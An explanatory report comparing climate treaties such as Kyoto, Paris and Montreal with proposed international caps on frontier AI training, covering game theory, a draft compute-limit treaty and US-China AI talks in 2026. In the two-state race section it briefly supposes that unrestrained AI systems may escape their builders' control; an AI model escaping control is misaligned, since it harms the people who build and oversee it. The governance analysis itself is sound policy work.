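# Climate treaty design and frontier AI agreements: which mechanisms would carry over and which would fail

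## What climate treaties do and what an AI agreement would have to do

Climate treaties are agreements in which states agree to limit greenhouse gases, chiefly the carbon dioxide that comes from burning coal, oil and gas. Governments have negotiated them since the early 1990s, and the difficulty throughout has been that the country that burns the fuel keeps the profit while the warming affects everyone. They have tried binding targets, voluntary pledges, reviews every five years, common reporting rules, lighter duties for poorer countries, decisions by consensus and a right to leave on notice.

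Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, also brings profit and power to the state that builds it and risk to other states. Some researchers and politicians want governments to limit how capable these systems become, or how quickly they improve. As of December 2026, no treaty set such limits. States that wanted one could draw on more than thirty years of experience with climate treaties, though the two problems are less alike than they first appear.

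### Four treaties

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is the parent treaty. Governments adopted it in May 1992 and opened it for signature at the Rio Earth Summit that June. It took effect in 1994, and almost every state joined. Its members, which include the European Union, are called Parties. The convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate, but it does not quantify that level. Industrialised countries accepted a loosely worded aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The convention mostly supplies procedure, including reporting duties, a secretariat, and an annual meeting called the Conference of the Parties (COP). It also establishes the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), under which all states share the duty to act but carry unequal shares of it.

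The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added legally binding emission limits to that framework. The limits applied to industrialised countries, at first for 2008 to 2012, but not to developing countries, including China and India. To take effect, the protocol needed at least 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Because the United States signed but never ratified it, the protocol could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia, and it came into force only in February 2005.

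The Paris Agreement of 2015 reversed the method by having each Party write its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Each Party must submit a new pledge every five years. The treaty obliges a Party to have a pledge and report on it, but not to meet its target. This design is called pledge and review. The common aim is to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Every five years a global stocktake assesses collective progress, and the Parties expect each new pledge to be stronger than the last. Negotiators call this expectation the ratchet.

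Emissions kept rising during these treaties. Fossil carbon dioxide emissions grew from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project. The treaties may well have slowed the growth, but they did not stop it.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of an environmental treaty that worked. It controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, which destroy the ozone layer that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The first version required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1999. As the scientific evidence grew stronger, the parties agreed in 1990 to a full phase-out, and in 1992 they moved its date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. Developing countries got ten extra years and a fund to help pay for the change. The protocol also barred members from trading the controlled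 chemicals with states that hadn't joined, and every UN member state eventually joined. The 2022 scientific assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme reported that nearly 99 percent of the banned substances had been phased out. It projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

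The Montreal Protocol had advantages that climate treaties lack. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs, and substitutes were within reach. The United States, the world's largest economy, also had reason to act even if no other country did. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) reports a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that cutting CFCs unilaterally would bring the country over $1 trillion in benefits at a cost of about $21 billion.

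### What capability restraint would limit

Capability restraint is a limit on how capable AI systems may become, or on how fast. It could take at least three forms.

A cap on training compute limits an input to AI development. Compute is the computing work used to train or run a system, counted in operations (FLOP). For example, 100,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second for 100 days perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations. A cap of 10²⁶ would prohibit that training run but allow one of eleven and a half days on the same chips. Such a cap is appealing because inspectors can count chips, buildings and power supplies. But compute is only a stand-in for capability. As training methods improve, developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed cap permits stronger systems every year.

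A capability threshold would target dangerous abilities directly by forbidding developers to build, or to release, a system that can do a named task, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or running AI research without people. It would depend entirely on tests. Evaluators usually learn what a model can do only after it has been built, and a developer who wants a low score can test half-heartedly.

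A pause stops the training of stronger systems for a time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading laboratories carried on. States that agreed to a pause would also need to agree on how it would end. They could set a relaxation condition in advance, so that the limit would loosen once, for instance, developers could show that their systems met an agreed safety standard.

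Rules on use, such as the EU AI Act's ban on scoring people on their social behaviour, do not limit how strong a model a company may build. The act also sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but developers may exceed it if they take on extra duties to evaluate their models and report serious incidents.

The distinction between limiting use and limiting capability affects enforcement as well as ambition. A state can break a rule on use in minutes because it already has the system. To break a limit on capability, it must first train a new system, which takes weeks or months and a great deal of hardware, and other Parties might notice in that time. They would be watching for breakout, in which a state cheats or withdraws and then passes the agreed limit before anyone can respond. But a capability limit also requires states to give up more. A rule on use excludes one application, while a cap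 sacrifices some part of everything the stronger system would have done, in medicine and industry as well as in war.

### Why states free-ride on climate

Suppose ten states can each pay 1 to cut emissions, and each payment gives each of the ten, including the payer, a benefit of 0.3. Each payment then yields a total benefit of 3, a net gain of 2 for the group, but the state that pays loses 0.7.

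That loss is the same whatever the others do. If the other nine all pay, a state that joins them ends with 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2, and a state that keeps its money ends with 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. If nobody else pays, a state that pays ends with −0.7, and one that doesn't ends with 0. Each state therefore does better by not paying, but if all ten refuse, each gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have had if all had paid. Economists use the term free-riding for benefiting from other people's payments without paying, and they call a situation like this a prisoner's dilemma.

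With the same numbers, the smallest group worth forming has four members. Three payers would each receive 0.9 and lose 0.1, while four would each receive 1.2 and gain 0.2. Suppose members keep paying only while the group covers its costs. In a group of four, a member that quits ends the arrangement and loses its gain of 0.2, so it stays. In a group of five, each member gains 0.5 but could get 1.2 by quitting while the other four carry on, so it quits. Only the group of four therefore holds together unaided. It produces a total gain of 8 for the ten states, compared with 20 under full cooperation. Barrett and other economists worked out results of this kind in the early 1990s. These results help explain why treaties tend to be either broad and undemanding or small and demanding. A trade rule like Montreal's is one way to get more states to join, because paying becomes the better choice once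 a state would lose more than 0.7 in trade by staying outside.

*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), by the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger, disputes that free-riding is the main obstacle to climate policy. It argues that governments mostly do not wait to see what other countries will do. Instead, national policy depends on whether the industries that lose from climate policy or the groups that gain from it have more political power at home. If this is right, a treaty that stops free-riding addresses the lesser problem. The same doubt would apply to AI, where a few very large companies have a great deal to lose from a cap.

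### Two states in an AI race

In a simple example, two states, A and B, can each restrain their AI development or race. The illustrative figures below are A's payoffs, and B's are symmetric.

| Outcome | Racing alone pays best | Racing also harms the racer |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B restrains | 4 | 2 |
| A restrains, B races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, A does better by racing whether B restrains (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with two players and far more at stake for a player who restrains while the other races.

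The only change in the right-hand column is that a state that races alone now gets 2, because its own unrestrained systems may also escape its control or otherwise harm it. A now prefers restraint if B restrains itself, but still prefers to race if B races. Economists call this an assurance game, because each side wants to keep the bargain as long as it is sure the other is keeping it.

Let p be the probability A assigns to B's restraint. In the assurance game, restraint gives A an average payoff of 3p and racing gives 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so restraint is the better choice when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives 3p + 1, which is greater than 3p for every value of p. Verification, meaning checks by other Parties or an independent body that a state does what it reports, can therefore settle an assurance game by itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect inspection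 leaves the temptation to race unchanged, so the agreement also needs a penalty or reward worth more than 1.

Fear of falling behind makes cooperation harder even in the assurance game. If A thinks a rival that races could later dictate terms to it, A's payoff for restraining alone might be −4 instead of 0. A will then hold back only if p is above five sixths.

Which column applies depends partly on AI itself and partly on what governments believe about it. A government that expects advanced AI to endanger whoever builds it will see an assurance game, while one that fears mainly the other side's AI will see a prisoner's dilemma. One government of the second kind is enough to prevent an agreement, because it will race and the other, expecting that, will race too. A race between both sides may also be worse for each than losing. Each would then want to race only if the other gave way, so each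 would try to look committed first.

### Five tests

The ten-state example and the two-state race differ in ways that determine whether a treaty mechanism can work. Five questions cover most of these differences.

1. Damage from one defector: how much does everyone else lose if a single state cheats or leaves? In the climate example one absentee cuts each state's benefit from 3 to 2.7. In the AI example it cuts the other state's payoff from 3 to 0.
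2. Number of states needed: how many must take part before restraint is worth its cost? In the climate example four of the ten are enough to break even, and all ten are needed for the full gain. Frontier AI might need only the United States and China at first, with the few places that make advanced chips.
3. Outside measurability: can others check compliance without taking the state's word for it? Fossil fuel leaves a trail in trade and energy statistics. Large data centres show up in satellite images and draw a lot of power, but neither fact tells an observer what the chips inside are computing.
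4. Speed: can the mechanism act before the thing it governs has moved on? Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute used for frontier training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Over the seven years that Kyoto spent between adoption and entry into force, even the lower rate would multiply it more than ten-thousandfold.
5. Reversibility: can the Parties repair a failure afterwards? A country that misses an emissions target can cut deeper later, at a price, though the extra warming in between is real. A trained model is a file. Whoever has a copy can make more, and the lead it confers may last.

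An AI agreement has an advantage on at least one of the five points, because it needs far fewer states. That ought to make the bargaining much easier than it is among nearly 200 Parties, and in a two-state agreement a free-rider could not hide among many other members. But any one of those few states can wreck the agreement.

### AI diplomacy in 2026

Governments have held talks about AI but have so far agreed to few limits on it. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump's second administration and China agreed to launch a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

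China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides in New York, Chinese state television reported (央视新闻, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*).

Xi's state visit to the United States followed within days, and at its end both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the exchange in November. ChinaTechNews printed both texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).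 Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, but the administration uses it as Trump's preferred word for AI, so the American title does not signal talks about limiting superhuman systems. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but Beijing's announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), kept to "artificial intelligence".

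The incident channel is much less clearly defined than the Cold War's red telephone, to which some commentators likened it. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Associated Press judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Its report, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the new working-level contacts as an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable.

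In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the Shenzhen talks later that month to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a reprint of a report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This item bears most on capability restraint, since two states could hardly agree on a capability threshold without first agreeing on how to test for it. The exchange would not commit either state to act on a test result. According to the same report, Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

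It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain "always" under human control. The account does not mention a session of the dialogue, and Bessent did not describe one in the interview he gave on his return.

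Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The evidence for the agreement is thin. It rests on one side's description, and the nearest thing in the Chinese account is Xi's general remark about human control. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen the same day, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war, and does not mention AI.

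Even on its strongest reading, the Shenzhen understanding limits only how AI is used. Both militaries could build systems as capable as they liked and still comply by keeping a person in the chain of command. Bessent made the same point when he insisted that it had "nothing to do with competition". He also called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which suggests that Washington sees a prisoner's dilemma. That same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. These export controls are the nearest thing to capability restraint now in force between the two countries, but the United States imposes them on China and accepts no limit in return.

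Outside the U.S.-China talks, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September. Five days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the UN the main channel for governing AI and the dialogue with Washington a complement, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump, by contrast, opposed global regulation that could constrain AI at the APEC meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

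## Binding national targets: the Kyoto Protocol and a cap on AI training

Neither Washington nor Beijing accepted a numerical limit in any of their 2026 talks. The Kyoto Protocol consisted largely of such limits, one for each industrialised country, with a penalty for exceeding them. It shows fairly well how a binding limit affects states that would rather not have one.

### Targets, allowances and the penalty

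Negotiators settled the targets country by country in December 1997. Annex B of the treaty, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), sets each country's target as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. Most of western Europe got 92 percent, the United States 93, and Canada and Japan 94. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at 100, while Australia could rise to 108 and Iceland to 110. Together, the countries aimed to cut their emissions to at least 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012.

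The protocol turned each country's percentage target into a five-year emissions budget. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92 percent received allowances for 92 × 5 = 460 million tonnes, which it could spread over the five years as it liked. One allowance covered one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, according to *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (2013) by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. A country that ran short could buy allowances from one with some to spare, or earn credits by paying for emission cuts abroad, including in developing countries. It could carry unused allowances over into the next period. Trading made sense because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so countries could make the cheapest cuts first.

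According to UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*, a country had 100 days after the expert review of its final emissions figures to buy any allowances it lacked. If it was still over its limit, an enforcement panel would declare it in breach and deduct 1.3 times the excess from its allowances for the next period, so a country 10 million tonnes over would lose 13 million tonnes of allowances. The country would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and it could not sell allowances until the panel reinstated it.

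A country that missed its target had a say in its own penalty, because the treaty allowed a change to a country's figure in Annex B only with that country's written consent. A country that expected a deduction could hold out for a looser target in the next period or refuse to take one. The penalty was also not legally binding, since the treaty required a formal amendment for that. The Parties considered such an amendment until their 2012 Doha conference, then closed the matter without adopting it, according to the UNFCCC's history of the compliance system.

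At Doha, governments agreed targets for the next period, 2013 to 2020, but Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take any. The amendment setting them did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. Until then, under the UNFCCC's Doha decisions, countries that did not apply the amendment provisionally would carry out their commitments "in a manner consistent with their national legislation".

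### Who stayed, who left and who complied

Months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 to reject any treaty that bound rich countries but set no commitments for developing ones. President Bill Clinton never submitted the protocol for a vote, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

Canada ratified in 2002 and then let its emissions grow. In December 2011, a day after that year's climate conference ended, it gave notice that it would leave. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said staying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on credits from abroad. The treaty let any Party leave on one year's notice once it had been a member for three years, so Canada was out by mid-December 2012, about two weeks before the five-year commitment period closed. No panel ever ruled on its overshoot, and Kyoto's penalty could apply only to countries that chose to stay.

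All the other countries complied. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, checked the final figures for the 36 countries that took part fully. Only nine had emitted more than their targets allowed: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was around 1 percent of the average annual emissions under the cap, and all nine covered their share with allowances and credits.

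As a group, the 36 countries beat their commitment by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but Shishlov and colleagues attributed 2.2 billion of that to "hot air". The economies of the former Soviet bloc collapsed after 1990, so targets based on 1990 emissions gave those countries far more allowances than they needed. If the United States and Canada had taken part, their excess emissions would have reduced the surplus by another 1 billion tonnes. Without the hot air and with those two countries included, the group would have missed its target by about 0.8 billion tonnes a year, though neither change alone would have put it over its limit.

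### Whether the targets changed anything

A country can meet a target it would have met anyway. So to measure Kyoto's effect, economists have to estimate what each country would have emitted without it, and their estimates differ.

Countries that ratify climate treaties may already be inclined to cut emissions, so *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) uses membership of the International Criminal Court to predict each country's Kyoto commitment. Governments that favor treaties tend to join both, but joining the court should not in itself affect emissions. The paper estimates that Kyoto commitments lowered domestic emissions by about 7 percent but did not lower countries' carbon footprints, which also count the emissions from producing imported goods. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points, and the paper concludes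 that Kyoto had "at best no effect on world-wide emissions".

Their later article, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), found that countries with targets increased the carbon embodied in their imports from countries without targets by about 8 percent, a shift economists call leakage. Simple accounting makes leakage look much larger. In 2011, *Rich Nations’ Greenhouse Gas Cuts Canceled Out by Imported Goods* in Inside Climate News reported a study in which Europe's 6 percent emissions cut shrank to 1 percent once outsourced production was counted. But that calculation doesn't separate Kyoto's effect from growth in Chinese exports that would have happened anyway.

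Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, doubted that the Kyoto targets had any effect. For each of 15 Western countries with targets, they built a synthetic twin, a weighted average of places without targets, chosen to match the country's emissions and economy in the years before the treaty. If Kyoto worked, the country's emissions should then have fallen below its twin's. None showed a statistically significant and lasting drop, whether the treaty's effect was measured from 1997, from ratification or from when it took effect. They also ran the test with twins built from US states, which resemble European countries more closely than developing countries do. The method can detect a large shock, since it picked up the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland's emissions.

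Almer and Winkler called the earlier estimates of a 7 to 10 percent reduction in emissions spurious. Emissions in rich and developing countries were already diverging before 1997, so a comparison that ignores this trend overstates the treaty's effect. The journal version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), is milder and reports "very little evidence" of a reduction.

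Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, applied a generalised form of the same method to all the treated countries together and found emissions about 7 percent below what they would have been without Kyoto. The two results may be less contradictory than they look, because a modest effect can be lost in the noise of a single country's figures and still show up in the group. However, a pooled estimate depends more heavily on its model of what drives emissions across countries.

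The targets plausibly cut domestic emissions by between 0 and 7 percent, and world emissions by less. The clearest gains came where governments turned a national target into law for companies. The EU did this with its carbon market, in which power stations and factories must hold a permit for each tonne they emit. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimated that the market cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, almost half of the reduction EU governments had promised under Kyoto.

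### A treaty that caps training runs

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction, published the nearest AI counterpart to Annex B. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence. The limits are on single training runs, and they apply to every member equally:

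| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These thresholds are low. According to the draft, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² operations in around a week. They would need about two years to reach 10²⁴, while the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would need less than three hours. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Developers could keep running those models, but they could not train new ones at that scale without an exemption, for instance for medical technology.

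Members would have to place every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, in a declared site, where inspectors and monitoring equipment would check its use. The draft would also restrict research on training methods that make general-purpose systems more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

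The draft has no equivalent of Kyoto's market in emissions allowances, and adding one would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ten countries that each emit a tonne warm the planet as much as one country that emits ten, but a single training run of 10²⁵ operations can yield a model that none of ten runs of 10²⁴ would match. Trading compute allowances would help the richest buyer assemble the large run that the treaty is meant to prevent.

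### When nobody knows where the danger starts

A cap is easiest to defend if disaster is known to lie just beyond it. *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, 2012) reports a laboratory game that tested how much that knowledge matters. Students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to twenty chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05, but if the pool held fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution, but the pledges were not binding.

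When players know the threshold, each has a reason to cooperate. If every player buys 15 chips, each spends €6 and avoids a €15 loss. Once the other nine have bought their 135 chips, a player does not gain by buying fewer than 15, because the whole group then misses the threshold. Most groups reached it, even when they knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

Barrett and Dannenberg then told some groups that the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and cooperation collapsed. Under that uncertainty, a €1 chip returns €0.05 to its buyer plus a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing the buyer's €15 loss, which is worth €0.15, so the buyer loses €0.80 on average. The group gains €2 from the same chip, so every player wants the others to buy it. Players still proposed ambitious targets but failed to pay for them, and catastrophe became all but certain.

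A follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), varied the width of the uncertain range. Behaviour changed sharply at a width of about 16 chips. With these payoffs, a €1 chip pays for itself only if the range is narrower than that, and narrowing a very wide range to a fairly wide one achieves little.

AI governance is on the wrong side of that line. In the 2026 conference version of their draft, Scher and colleagues repeat that "nobody knows what scale of training" would produce particularly dangerous abilities. If the dangerous scale could be anywhere from 10²⁵ to 10²⁹ operations, a government that approves a run slightly larger than its rival's gets a sure advantage and adds only a small chance of disaster. Its rival can reason the same way about the next run. Better tests of dangerous abilities would help, but the 2014 result suggests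 they would have to locate the danger quite precisely before governments behaved differently.

The size of the loss could change this calculation. With a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, a €1 chip becomes worth buying once the loss exceeds €95. Scher and colleagues base their case on the risk of human extinction. A government that shared their fear might hold back even with no idea where the threshold was, but few governments share it. Laboratory players with a small sum at stake are also an imperfect guide to how two nuclear powers would behave when they can watch and respond to each other.

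A treaty can also set a clear limit where the danger threshold is unknown. Nobody knows whether a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations is dangerous, but members could know that it would bring sanctions. Knowing this would discourage them from crossing the limit, as the known threshold did for players in the game. The approach depends entirely on the penalty, which was the weakest part of Kyoto.

### The cap against the five tests

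Kyoto could tolerate a defector more easily than an AI agreement could. Canada produces less than 2 percent of the world's emissions, so its exit made little difference to the climate. A single state that trained a dangerous AI system could quickly harm everyone. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving AI chips in existence makes breakout faster. If members destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and would rely on inspection and the threat of force to compensate for the faster breakout.

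A cap on AI training would need fewer states than a cap on emissions, though two would be enough only for a short time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. After that, training could move to countries outside the agreement, much as some carbon-heavy production did under Kyoto. The draft tries to prevent this by denying chips to those countries. It would also hold each member responsible for its share of a project that spans several countries, for example when a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

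On outside measurability, Kyoto could rely largely on fuel statistics, while a training cap needs inspectors inside the data centres.

The draft's biggest improvement on Kyoto is speed. The head of its technical body could tighten a threshold immediately when delay would pose a security risk. The change would last thirty days unless an executive council approved it for longer. That council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Either could therefore end a tightening after thirty days, just as a Kyoto country could refuse a stricter target in Annex B.

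Kyoto's penalty fails the test of reversibility because a smaller compute budget five years later would not take a forbidden model away from the state that trained it. By then, the model might have helped design its successors. A useful penalty has to stop a training run while it is under way or be severe enough to deter every government from starting one. The draft's enforcement measures begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and leave room for members to disrupt a project by other means.

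### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Even if every state complies, a fixed cap weakens as fast as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations two years from now would match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ today, and one five years from now would match about 2.4 × 10²⁶. To keep capability constant, the treaty would have to lower the ban to 10²², the threshold below which training is now unrestricted, in a little over four years. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from sixteen H100s to one in about two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which the proposers doubt would work in practice and consider wrong in principle.

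Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, according to the same estimate. Inspectors would have little warning of a jump like that.

In the draft, the proposers respond by setting the ban low enough to leave a buffer, letting the technical body lower it further, and restricting the research itself. The research restriction matters most. The proposers concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that it is feasible here because few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 research staff and suspect that only hundreds are critical. Governments could keep in touch with these people and monitor where they work. Approved runs could use only techniques on an official list, so an unfamiliar method in an inspected run would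 be evidence of banned research.

This answer is serious, but it has gaps. The proposers admit that a handful of researchers with common hardware could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. Existing models are another source of new algorithms. When the draft appeared, the proposers thought it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could advance the field much by themselves. Models have become far better at research since then, and the draft allows them to keep running. The longer governments wait, the more they would have to monitor what AI systems do as well as how developers train them, which is harder and more intrusive than monitoring training alone.

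Still, the research limits do not have to work perfectly. If the danger begins with training runs of 10²⁶ operations using 2025 methods, a ban at 10²⁴ leaves a hundredfold margin. That margin would last about four years at the historical rate of improvement in methods. If the restrictions slowed improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, it would last about eleven, although one discovery as large as the transformer would use up nearly five of those years.

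## Self-set national pledges under the Paris Agreement

Under Kyoto, governments that disliked their emissions targets left the treaty or refused the next set. The Paris Agreement avoids that problem by letting each government choose its own target, with no penalty for missing it.

### What Article 4 requires

Much depends on the verbs. In a treaty, "shall" creates a duty and "should" only recommends, while "will" falls somewhere between the two. The main provisions of Article 4, in the text that the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Paris Agreement* (2016) reprints, use all three:

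| What the Party does | Verb in Article 4 |
|---|---|
| Prepares, communicates and maintains an NDC | shall |
| Pursues domestic measures aimed at meeting it | shall |
| Submits a new NDC every five years, with enough information for others to understand it | shall |
| Accounts for its emissions under the NDC | shall |
| Makes each NDC stronger than the last, and as ambitious as it can | will |
| Sets an absolute target for its whole economy, if it is a developed country | should |
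| Meets its NDC | no duty, though the Party "intends" to |

Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, describes the duties on emission cuts as binding obligations of conduct. Doctors have this kind of obligation, since they must treat patients competently but need not guarantee a cure. A government breaches Article 4 if it files a pledge and then does nothing about it, but not if it brings in a sensible carbon tax and still misses its target.

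Lawyers are still working out how much effort the duty demands. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised, in a non-binding opinion, that a pledge must reflect the country's highest possible ambition and that the government must make a serious effort to fulfil it. *States' Obligations in Relation to Nationally Determined Contributions under the Paris Agreement* (Sarenkova and Khlebnova, 2026) examines the duty in light of such opinions and the negotiating history.

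On the last day of the conference, American officials noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, a wording that nearly prevented the agreement. A duty of that kind would probably have required the US Senate's consent, which President Barack Obama had no chance of getting. The UN secretariat changed the word to "should" and described the original as a typing error.

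### Why almost every state joined

Obama could join without Senate approval because the binding parts of the agreement were mostly procedural and he set the US target himself. The agreement also addressed the Senate's 1997 complaint about Kyoto, since China and India now had to file pledges too. Developing countries could accept this because they chose the form of their pledges as well as the size. China could promise that its emissions would peak, and India could promise to cut emissions per unit of economic output, while the EU promised an absolute cut.

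Governments also knew what they were joining, because more than 180 countries had filed draft pledges before the Paris conference ended. No government had to fear that a target would be imposed on it on the last night of bargaining. The agreement entered into force in November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption, whereas the Kyoto Protocol took seven years. Nearly every state became a Party, although the United States has since left.

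Joining required little of governments for the same reason. A government could pledge what it already planned to do and comply fully, so based on the ten-state example, one would expect a broad and undemanding treaty. In 2015, it was still unclear whether the pledges would become demanding later.

### What the pledges add up to

Two groups estimate every year how much warming the pledges would allow. One is the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), whose *Emissions Gap Report* appeared on 21 October 2026. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives its main projections. The other is Climate Action Tracker, a research consortium that published Climate Action Tracker's *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026) in November. Their estimates of warming by 2100 are close:

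| Assumption | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Governments continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| They meet every pledge for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| They also meet their formal long-term targets | | 2.1°C |
| They meet everything they have announced, including net-zero targets | | 1.9°C |

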